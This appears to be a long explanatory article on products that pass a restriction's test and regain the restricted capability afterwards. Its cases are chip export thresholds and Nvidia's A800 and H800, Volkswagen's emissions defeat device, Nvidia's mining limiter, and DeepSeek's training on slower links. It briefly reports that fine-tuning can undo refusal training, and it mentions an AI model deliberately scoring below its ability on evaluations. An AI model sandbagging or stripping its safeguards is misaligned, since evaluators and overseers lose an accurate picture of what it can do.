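# Products that pass a restriction's test and regain the restricted capability afterwards

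## Restrictions and the measurements used to enforce them

Governments and companies restrict artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent certain people from gaining certain abilities. The United States limits exports of advanced computer chips to make it harder for China to train the largest AI models for military use. AI developers train their models to refuse requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. The European Union puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. To decide whether a particular chip or model falls under a restriction, governments and companies measure the speed of the chip, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, or the number of arithmetic operations in its training.

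A product may fall below a restriction's cut-off when it is tested and still, after some weeks of engineering, give its user the capability the restriction was meant to prevent. An early example is Nvidia's A800, a chip made for Chinese buyers with links just slow enough to fall under the American limit. Another is a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests until someone trains it a little further.

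### Why inspectors measure a substitute

Inspectors at a port cannot test a chip for the restricted capability itself, because that capability does not exist yet. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes the aim of the American chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023 as limiting China's ability to use large-scale AI systems to develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. That use would happen perhaps years after the sale, in a building no inspector will enter, on thousands of chips bought in several lots. A chip's data sheet, however, already lists its operations per second.

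*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists several problems with testing a finished model's capabilities. Thorough tests take a great deal of expert work, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer a lot. The most serious problem is that it is hard to prove that a capability is absent, since a failed attempt may only mean that the tester asked badly. A fully realistic test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would also produce a weapon, so evaluators use written questions and harmless stand-in tasks instead. Finally, capabilities can be tested only once a model exists, whereas developers can estimate the computation for a training run before it starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data.

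Heim and Koessler centre their argument on a trade-off between legal certainty and accuracy. Quantities that are easy to measure make it clear who falls under a rule, but they tend to track the danger loosely. Training computation correlates with a model's error in predicting text, the error correlates with what the model can do, and what it can do correlates with the harm it might cause. Each of these correlations is loose, and the looseness accumulates. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using crude measures only to trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator, and using closer testing to decide whether to impose expensive ones. Other fields take the same approach. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full risk assessment.

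Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, count the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws and bills that treat computation as a proxy for risk. They call this approach flawed, partly because a small model in a sensitive setting can also do harm. This objection is stronger against a rule that uses computation alone than against one that uses it as a first filter before a finer assessment.

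When a restriction's measurement is hard to check directly, regulators sometimes use a proxy for it. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs, have no technology to screen an incoming design file for the performance figures in the American rule, according to CSET. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rule, therefore gave them a cruder test. A foundry must investigate further if a design has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

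### Notation

Call the thing that a rule or policy is there to keep from a user the *restricted capability*, and the quantity that inspectors check in its place, with its cut-off, the *measured criterion*. Write C for the capability that a user gets from a product in use, and c* for the level it should stay below. Write M for the measurement on the product as submitted. The product passes if M is below m*. The troublesome products are those for which

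M < m* and C > c*.

Suppose a country wants no foreign buyer to complete more than four large training runs a year on a thousand chips. The restricted capability, C, is then the number of runs per year, and its limit, c*, is 4. Customs officers cannot count future runs, so they measure how fast each chip exchanges data with its neighbours, in gigabytes per second (GB/s), and let through any chip below 500 GB/s.

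| Invented chip | Link speed, M | Result of the check | Runs per year in use, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 600 | blocked | 6 |
| Birch | 400 | passed | 2 |
| Cedar | 900 | blocked | 1 |
| Dogwood | 400 | passed | 3 on delivery, 5 after the buyer rewrites its software |

The rule gives the result the officers want for Alder and Birch. It blocks Cedar needlessly, because Cedar has fast links but slow arithmetic. Dogwood is harmless on delivery, but the buyer's engineers then rewrite their training software so that the chips exchange less data, which lets them do five runs a year on Dogwood. Rewriting the software is a *restoration route*, which is any way to regain the restricted capability after the check. The engineers' salaries and months of work are part of the route's *restoration cost*, which covers money, computation, data, skill and time.

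Lowering m* would not help here, because Birch and Dogwood have the same link speed and no cut-off on link speed can separate them. The officers would have to measure something else as well. Whether C exceeds c* also depends on whether the user has the means to use the product in a certain way. A buyer without good engineers, for example, stays at three runs a year with Dogwood.

### How chips train and run a large model

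A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A program combines them with a text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, to predict the next token. In training, the program predicts a token, compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication of large tables of numbers.

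The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that speed, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach the Act's threshold.

One chip is also too small to train a large model. *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a textbook written at Google DeepMind, explains how engineers spread the work over thousands of chips. Adding chips eventually stops helping, because each one shortens the arithmetic but adds to the traffic between chips. The book's chapter on training, *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, starts with the simplest scheme, in which every chip holds a full copy of the weights, receives its own share of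 the text and calculates how it would change each weight. The chips then exchange these proposed changes, average them, update their copies and move on to the next portion of text. With a common training method, this takes about 10 bytes of memory per weight, so a chip with 96 gigabytes can handle a model of roughly 9 billion weights at most. For larger models, each chip keeps only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest from its neighbours shortly before it needs them. Engineers can also split individual tables of weights across chips, but the chips then have to swap intermediate results inside every layer, which holds up the arithmetic.

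The rate at which chips exchange data with one another is the *interconnect bandwidth*. If a chip can calculate and communicate at the same time, a training step takes about as long as the slower of the two. For the simplest scheme this gives a neat condition. The links do not hold up the work as long as

tokens per chip in each step > chip speed ÷ interconnect bandwidth.

For Google's TPU v5p chip, using its links along only one direction, the right-hand side is about 4.6 × 10^14 operations per second divided by 1.8 × 10^11 bytes per second, or 2,550 tokens. Halving the link speed doubles this to 5,100. The engineers can then either give each chip twice as much text per step, though very large amounts bring diminishing returns in learning, or keep the total text per step fixed and use half as many chips. Slow links therefore make training on many chips less efficient, to a degree that depends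 on how well the engineers arrange the work.

Generating text strains a different part of the chip, its memory. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, divide the process into two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, and the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast this goes. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token. The rate at which the chip can read from memory is its *memory bandwidth*.

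Rough arithmetic shows that in this second phase the chip spends far more time reading memory than calculating. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. Nvidia's H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from memory and performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to *All About Rooflines*, an earlier chapter of the same textbook. Reading the weights once therefore takes nearly 5 milliseconds, while the calculations for one token, about two operations per weight, take under 0.02 milliseconds. A single user can get at most around 200 tokens per second, and doubling the chip's arithmetic speed wouldn't raise that limit. When the chip serves many users at once, one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them, but the chip must also reread each conversation's own store of earlier results for every new token. For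 a 70-billion-weight Llama model and a text of 128,000 tokens, Patel and Singh put that store at 43 gigabytes.

The three speeds are separate figures on the data sheet, and they do not grow in step. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, compiled them for successive generations of chips:

| Nvidia chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) |
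|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 1,500 | 600 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3,300 | 900 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

Between the A100 and the B200, arithmetic became about seven times faster, but the links between chips became only three times faster. A chip designer can limit one measure of performance without limiting the others. The effect on the buyer depends on whether they want to train models or run them.

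### From weights to a working product

*Pretraining* is the long first stage of training. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with advisers from more than 30 countries. The resulting model has broad knowledge, and some of that knowledge is dangerous unless the developer has filtered the data.

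*Fine-tuning* is further training of the finished model on a smaller dataset, for instance of medical images or polite conversations. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes around 1% as much computation as pretraining. *Refusal training* is fine-tuning that makes a model decline certain requests. It does not remove what the model has learned, so more fine-tuning can undo it.

Other improvements don't change the weights. A model can use more computation while answering a question by writing out intermediate steps before its final answer. This *inference-time compute* has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. A developer can also surround the model with a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory, repeated attempts or other models as helpers. A model that pursues a goal through such software with little human supervision is called an AI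 agent. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. A count of operations that stops at the end of pretraining does not reflect any of these improvements.

Who can make such changes depends on how the developer releases the model. Many models are available only through the provider's service. Users send requests to a model running on the provider's computers and never receive the weights. The provider can filter requests, monitor for misuse, fix a fault for all users at once, or close an account. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the service, under the provider's supervision.

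With an *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and change them. Bengio and colleagues name several benefits: researchers can study the model, small developers can adapt it to neglected languages, and hospitals or firms can keep sensitive data on their own premises. However, the developer cannot recall the model, because deleting it from a hosting site doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

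### Component, model and system

A restriction can test a component, a model or a deployed system. The American chip rule tests components. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, using whichever bit length gives the highest value. For the A100, that is 312 × 16, or 4,992, slightly above the original threshold of 4,800. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic dies and roughly indicates how modern the chip is. CSET explains that the rule treats everything on a circuit board as one component, so a manufacturer gains nothing by mounting several weak chips on one board. But a board's rating does not show how many boards a buyer will later connect.

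Checks on a model cover its weights and history, measuring how much computation went into it, how it answers test questions and how often it refuses. A deployed system is the model together with everything around it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Heim and Koessler similarly separate weights and source code from everything else, but they note that there was no commonly accepted definition and ask regulators to provide one.

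A test of the deployed system comes closest to C, since it includes the tools and filters that users will encounter. Even so, Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", in which results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. Tests often overstate everyday usefulness, but for a restricted capability the harmful mistake is a low score for a product that turns out to be capable of more.

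Whether a product passes can depend on whether the test covers the whole system or only the model. For example, a chatbot may have a filter that blocks every dangerous answer its model would otherwise give. It would pass a test of the system but fail a test of the model. If the developer later publishes the model's weights, the passing result no longer applies, because people can run the model without the filter.

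## What counts as meeting the test while keeping the capability

A product can measure below m* and still give its user more than c* for quite different reasons. The maker may have installed software that detects the inspector's test, or engineering may have advanced so far that an old cut-off no longer means much. Regulators need different remedies for these, so it helps to define the pattern narrowly. A product fits it when three conditions hold:

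1. The product really meets the measured criterion. An inspector who repeated the measurement under the same conditions, but with nothing to mark it as a test, would get the same result.
2. The users whom the rule targets can obtain the restricted capability in use, at a restoration cost they can bear.
3. The maker chose the design with the criterion in view.

The capability is available to a user who can afford the cheapest way to restore it, so the same product can fit the pattern for a state laboratory and not for a hobbyist. The design condition requires only that the maker knew the cut-off and shaped the product to fit it. The maker may still have sincerely hoped that the limit would hold.

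### Neighbouring cases

| Case | Really meets the criterion | Capability available at a bearable cost | Designed with the criterion in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern | yes | yes | yes |
| Honest redesign | yes | no | yes |
| Smuggling | no | yes | no |
| False reporting | no | yes | sometimes |
| Product that detects the test | no | yes | yes |
| Threshold that technology outgrows | yes | yes | no |

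In an honest redesign, the maker slows a chip to get under the cut-off, and the buyer cannot restore the lost capability. On the day of sale, nobody may be able to tell this chip from one whose capability can be restored. The difference becomes clear only after capable engineers have tried to restore it, and the result may surprise the maker as much as the regulator.

Smuggling does not count, because a smuggler does not try to pass the test. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the US Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also spoke of "remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), in other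 words a Chinese developer using chips that stay in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Remote access does not count either, because the developer gets the capability from an ordinary fast chip that nobody redesigned to pass the test.

In false reporting, the maker of a chip that is too fast writes a lower figure on the data sheet. An inspector can catch this by measuring the chip. A product that detects the test is harder to catch because it produces a passing value when measured. An AI model that scores below its ability of its own accord resembles such a product, except that its developer did not intend the behaviour.

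When technology outgrows a threshold, the figures can look the same as when makers design around it. For example, better training methods might let models trained with fewer operations than a legal limit do what only larger ones could do before. If nobody had the limit in mind, the regulator can lower it and expect the new limit to work for a while. But a maker who designs around a limit will respond to a new one with a new design. The US Commerce Department updated its chip rule in October 2023 to cover the chips Nvidia had made for China, and Nvidia responded by designing three more, according to *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023).

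### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-known product that detected its test was a car. American regulators certify a car by running it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds and measuring its exhaust. One of the limits is on nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which harm people's health. The rule restricts pollution rather than a capability, but regulators enforce it in the same way, using a laboratory measurement to represent years of driving.

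*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports emissions measured outside the laboratory. The study was small, with funding of about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Before testing, researchers at West Virginia University scanned three diesel cars for fault codes and found none. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California, on highways, in cities and through hills. They also drove one car for nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

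One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx on the five routes, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly rural route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The two worst cars then passed on rollers at a California Air Resources Board laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The first car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Cold engines could not explain the difference, because the researchers had warmed them up before the road tests.

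Thompson and colleagues did not generalise beyond their three cars. A high reading on the road does not prove cheating, since a laboratory cycle covers only some kinds of driving and a car with no cheating software may still have high emissions on a steep hill. But the gap between the road and laboratory results was large enough for regulators to demand an explanation. WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second engine calibration, intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

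The first official notice to Volkswagen concerned about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines, which emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Investigators then found similar software in 3.0-litre models, which emitted up to nine times the limit. The total came to about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a chronology by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

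The laboratory figures were accurate for a car with its full emission controls on, but drivers got a car with those controls turned down. The definition includes the word "really" to exclude such cases. Nvidia's A800 differs because its links run at the same speed for an inspector as for a buyer. An inspector can expose a test-detecting product by taking the usual measurement in an unexpected way, but measuring an A800's links again would reveal nothing new.

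### Nvidia's half-speed graphics cards

In early 2021 many people were buying graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. A miner's computer repeated a calculation many millions of times per second in the hope of a reward, and the miner's income depended on its speed, called the hash rate. Nvidia wanted to sell its graphics cards to people who play video games and a separate line of processors to miners, so it limited Ethereum mining on its new card, the GeForce RTX 3060. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced on Nvidia's behalf that the card's driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent.

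The limit made mining less profitable. Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about $5 a day in profit. At the list price of $329, it paid for itself in about 66 days. At half speed that took at least twice as long, which made the purchase riskier because cryptocurrency prices could collapse at any time.

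Nvidia told reporters that the RTX 3060's limit on Ethereum mining was "not just a driver thing", according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. The driver, the chip and the card's built-in firmware had to complete a secure exchange, which was supposed to keep out altered software. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia itself undid the limit by releasing a developer driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiting code. The card accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia said it had "inadvertently" included code for internal development and withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because a few of the other checks still worked.

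In May 2021 Nvidia began shipping revised cards whose firmware rejected drivers older than a set version. It also extended the mining limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate" on the box (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). Nvidia could target mining because Ethereum's calculation consists almost entirely of random memory reads, a pattern very different from that of a game, according to Smith (2021), *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*. The limited cards performed as before in games and other computing.

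This version worked fully for about three months. In August 2021 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced a way to reach 70 percent of full speed. In May 2022 it reached 100 percent on every limited card except two models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Later that month it reached 90 percent on those two, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

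On 15 September 2022, Ethereum changed to a system that needs no mining. About a month later, Nvidia removed the limiter in driver 522.25 without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). The magazine PC Gamer then tested the old and new drivers on one RTX 3080 Ti by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical calculation. The rate rose from 75 million to over 103 million calculations per second with the new driver, according to *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*. Only the software had changed, so the chip must have been capable of the higher speed all along.

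Nvidia's limiter detected mining itself, whereas Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test. A reviewer and a miner who ran the same mining program with the same driver got the same halved speed, so the cards really met Nvidia's criterion. They also fit the rest of the definition once there was a cheap way to restore their mining speed, even though Nvidia apparently wanted the limit to hold, since it repaired the limit and extended it to more cards.

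Restoring the capability also took some people far more effort than others. NiceHash's programmers spent months on the problem, and everyone else then downloaded the result. When software can restore a capability, an estimate based on the first user's effort will be far too high for later users, who need little more than a copy.

### Where the capability is during the test

A product can pass a test and keep a capability that the test does not measure. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports that the A800 was essentially an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s, in response to a rule that caught chips at 600 and above. Nvidia did not reduce the chip's arithmetic speed. To detect this, an inspector would also need to check arithmetic speed, which is listed on the data sheet.

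The maker may instead have suppressed the capability in a way that others can reverse, as Nvidia did with its graphics cards and as refusal training does. More measurements of the product as delivered will not show that the capability can be restored. A tester has to try to restore it, with roughly the skill and resources of the people who will later try.

Sometimes the product lacks the capability when it is tested, and users add it from outside. They may connect many modest chips into a cluster, or give a weak model a search engine and a stronger model to consult. A tester could measure every property of the single chip or the bare model and still miss the capability. Testers therefore have to test the combination, which means guessing what users will combine.

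A program like NiceHash's is a case of reversible suppression, because it released mining speed that the chip already had. It can look like supply from outside because the miner added the program to the card. A single product can also keep its capability in more than one way. The same card had capability in a dimension that Nvidia had chosen not to restrict, since the limiter left some other currencies at full speed. Miners used the card's idle capacity by mining one of those currencies alongside Ethereum.

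### Whether designing to the line is wrong

Some of Nvidia's critics hold that a company does wrong when it designs a chip to fall just under an export limit, even if every sale is legal. Laid out in steps, their argument runs like this:

1. The company knows the purpose of the limit, because the government has announced it.
2. The company also knows that officials use a number only because they cannot measure the restricted capability itself.
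3. It designs a product below the number in the knowledge that buyers will still get the capability.
4. Anyone who knowingly supplies what a rule exists to withhold contributes to the harm that the rule is there to prevent, whatever the inspector's instrument shows.
5. Where the harm is to national security, the profit from the sale does not excuse the contribution.

The design is therefore wrongful even though it is lawful. Andrew Feldman, who heads the rival chip company Cerebras, came close to this argument in November 2023, when he said that if the government sets a rule on a matter of national policy, "you obey the spirit, not just the letter" (Tom's Hardware, *Cerebras Boss Calls Nvidia ‘Un-American’ for Sanctions-Swerving GPUs*). Feldman had a commercial interest in saying so, and Cerebras had no Chinese business to lose. The US House Select Committee on China later made the third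 step into an accusation, alleging in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) that Huang had directed Nvidia to design a modified chip specifically to exploit loopholes left by the October 2023 rule.

Nvidia had already made its defence when it introduced the A800 in November 2022. A spokesperson said in Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip* (2022) that the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that no one could reprogram it to exceed the limit. That assurance rules out a repeat of the graphics-card episode, in which new software lifted the limit, but it concerns link speed, the quantity the test measures. It doesn't cover how much a buyer can do with 400 GB/s, which the critics' third step depends on.

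The defence depends mostly on the word "clear". A government that publishes a cut-off tells companies what they may sell as well as what they may not, and it could have set the cut-off lower. On this view, the critics' second step is mistaken because the number, even if it is a poor substitute for the purpose, also reflects a decision about how much trade to give up for how much security. A company that held back further would replace the government's decision with its own guess, and would lose business to competitors that followed the rule as written.

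Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, rejected this way of working on 2 December 2023. She warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off so that China could still use it for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." At the same event she complained, "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line", as quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*. Yet she conceded that export controls had traditionally worked this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023). She wanted to replace this with a continuous conversation, in which the department's engineers would tell the companies' engineers what the department intended to deny China. Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidelines".

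Nine days later Raimondo sounded much friendlier, saying in an interview carried by Cyprus Mail (2023) that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most AI chips would serve commercial purposes. She said only the most powerful chips, which would let China train frontier models, had to be kept out. She quoted Huang as telling her, "Tell us the rules, we'll work with you." Her department was by then examining "every spec of every new chip", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Looking Into Nvidia's AI Chips for China, Raimondo Says* (2023).

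These remarks weaken the critics' first step. The rule was meant to block some uses and permit others, so a company that consulted its purpose would still have had to ask where the boundary lay. That purpose has also changed since, and it is hard to hold a company to the spirit of a policy that changes this much between the design of a chip and its sale. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for such chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

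The defence is most persuasive the first time, when a company can take the cut-off as the government's considered choice. Once officials have moved the cut-off to catch the company's last design and explained why, the company can hardly claim to have misread them. Even then, officials share the responsibility if they knew before the sale what the new chip could do and let it through. But if the maker knew of an easy way to restore the capability and didn't tell officials, the critics' argument seems right to me even without appealing to the "spirit" of the rule, because officials made their decision without a fact that the maker had.

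Three years later, Huang still held that NVIDIA's duty was to follow the letter of the rules. He told the Senate committee that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully", as quoted in Xinhua's *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to "comply fully" with U.S. policy* (2026).

### Whether intent matters to an evaluator

An evaluator deciding whether a product delivers the restricted capability doesn't need to consider the maker's motives, because the inequality C > c* doesn't include intent. A miner using NiceHash's software got the same speed whether or not Nvidia wanted the limit to hold.

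Evidence of intent can still help the evaluator decide which products to examine. A maker who aims for a cut-off will tend to land just below it and give up as little as possible of what customers pay for, so a product slightly below the cut-off deserves closer examination than one far below it. The maker's conduct after the sale can also change the restoration cost. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, wrote that Nvidia had given technical support to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that used the H800, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. He quoted Nvidia's description of the result as "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware", according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). A prosecutor might treat this as evidence of Nvidia's intent, while an evaluator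 would lower the estimate of K because a buyer with the manufacturer's help needs fewer engineers and less time.

Intent matters more to a court, but only where the law forbids something the maker did. If a rule only sets a numerical limit, selling a chip below that limit is legal whatever the seller intended. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, prohibits defeat devices, which the EPA describes as any device that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required part of the emission controls. Because this describes what the device does, an engineer can check it without reading the company's correspondence.

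## Chips with slower links and how DeepSeek trained on them

The American chip rule of October 2022 relied on numbers alone. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

1. Its total processing performance (TPP) was 4,800 or more.
2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, counting all its inputs and outputs in both directions.

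The bureau reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial, so the rule came close to banning chips that met both conditions. A chip that met only one condition needed no such licence.

Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. The rule did not count the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in a table of numbers, or traffic between a chip and its memory. The link condition covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed rate, so a software limit like the one on Nvidia's graphics cards would not have been enough to exempt a chip. The bureau also controlled computers, but only if at least one chip inside met both conditions, so a buyer could fill a hall with chips that each met only one.

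Part of the American strategy was to avoid a shock that would drive Chinese firms to abandon US chips and develop their own, according to The Financial Express' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023). The rules restricted only chips that met both conditions, so many chips stayed on sale. The link condition singled out the chips best suited to working in large groups, as they do when developers train large models.

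### Same arithmetic, slower links

Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992, 4 percent above the processing threshold, and its 600 GB/s links exactly met the link threshold. The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so the A800, which has the same TPP but slower 400 GB/s links, was exempt.

Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, explains that Nvidia can modify its chips after manufacture because it designs them to tolerate defects. To make the A800, it blew fuses on finished A100s, which slowed their links but left their processing power unchanged. Officials had assumed that a special chip for China would take the usual several years to develop. Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter. Even if it meant its fiscal quarter, which ended on 31 October according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S.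 Export Control List*, production began less than four weeks after the rule appeared.

The newer H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and links that run at 900 GB/s. When Nvidia introduced a Chinese version, the H800, in March 2023, it declined to say how the two differed. An industry source put the H800's link speed at about half the H100's, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban* (2023). Data Center Dynamics reported around 300 GB/s, apparently by halving the A100's 600 instead of the H100's 900. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who used the chip at DeepSeek, settle the question in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, which gives the reduction as 900 to 400 GB/s. That means 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 is achievable in practice.

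The same paper shows that the H800 kept its arithmetic speed. Zhao and colleagues report that each chip ran at 432 trillion operations per second during training, or 43.73 percent of its 16-bit peak. The peak is therefore about 988 trillion, practically the same as the H100's. Nvidia did reduce the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for language models.

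| Chip | TPP (threshold 4,800) | Links in GB/s (threshold 600) | Licence needed under the 2022 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | no |

A Chinese company could thus buy a chip with processing power more than three times the threshold. How much it could do with thousands of these chips depended on how well its engineers coped with the slower links between them.

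### The traffic inside DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and described the work in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The chips sat in 256 servers, or nodes, of eight chips each. Chips in the same server exchange data over NVLink, the Nvidia connection that is slower on the H800, and chips in different servers use InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network.

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of weights called experts, and a small routing step picks eight of them for each token. Each of these layers also has one expert that handles every token. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training computation at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token.

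This design requires less arithmetic but more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. In 58 of the model's 61 layers, a token's intermediate result, a list of 7,168 numbers, has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the experts' results have to travel back. Without further measures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

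### How DeepSeek coped with the traffic

DeepSeek put eight network cards in each server, one per chip. Each card can carry 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s) in each direction, or about 40 GB/s after allowing for delays and small messages. Zhao and colleagues describe the cards as compensation for the slower NVLink, although the cards add capacity only between servers.

During training, the engineers also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits individual tables of weights across chips, because it requires the chips to exchange data within every layer and the H800's NVLink was too slow for this. Without it, each chip has to hold whole tables, so DeepSeek had to save memory elsewhere. For example, the training program discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed.

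DeepSeek instead divided the model's layers into 16 stages of about four layers each, with each stage passing its results to the next. Text moves through the stages in small batches, forward to make predictions and then backward to work out how to change the weights. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, pairs a batch moving forward with another moving backward, so that a chip can calculate for one while the other's data are in transit. DualPipe also feeds in batches from both ends, which reduces the time that stages are idle.

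Suppose that a portion of the work needs one unit of time for calculation and one for exchanging data. Perfect overlap cuts the total from 2 to 1. Doubling the link speed without overlap cuts it from 2 to 1.5. With overlap, the total stays at 1, because a faster link saves no time once the exchange can finish while the chip is calculating.

The overlap took up processing capacity and memory. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each H800's 132 processing units for managing communication, and DualPipe needs two copies of the model's weights. The chips were still idle for about 2 seconds of every 20-second training step, according to timings from Zhao and colleagues.

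DeepSeek then adapted the model to the network. The H800's NVLink is slower than the H100's but still three to four times as fast as a network card. A chip therefore sends a token to another server only once, and NVLink forwards it to every chip there that holds one of the token's experts. If a token's eight experts sat in eight different servers, it would cross the network eight times. DeepSeek limited the router to experts in at most four servers, so a token crosses at most four times. As a result, the router must sometimes pass over a better-matching expert in a fifth server.

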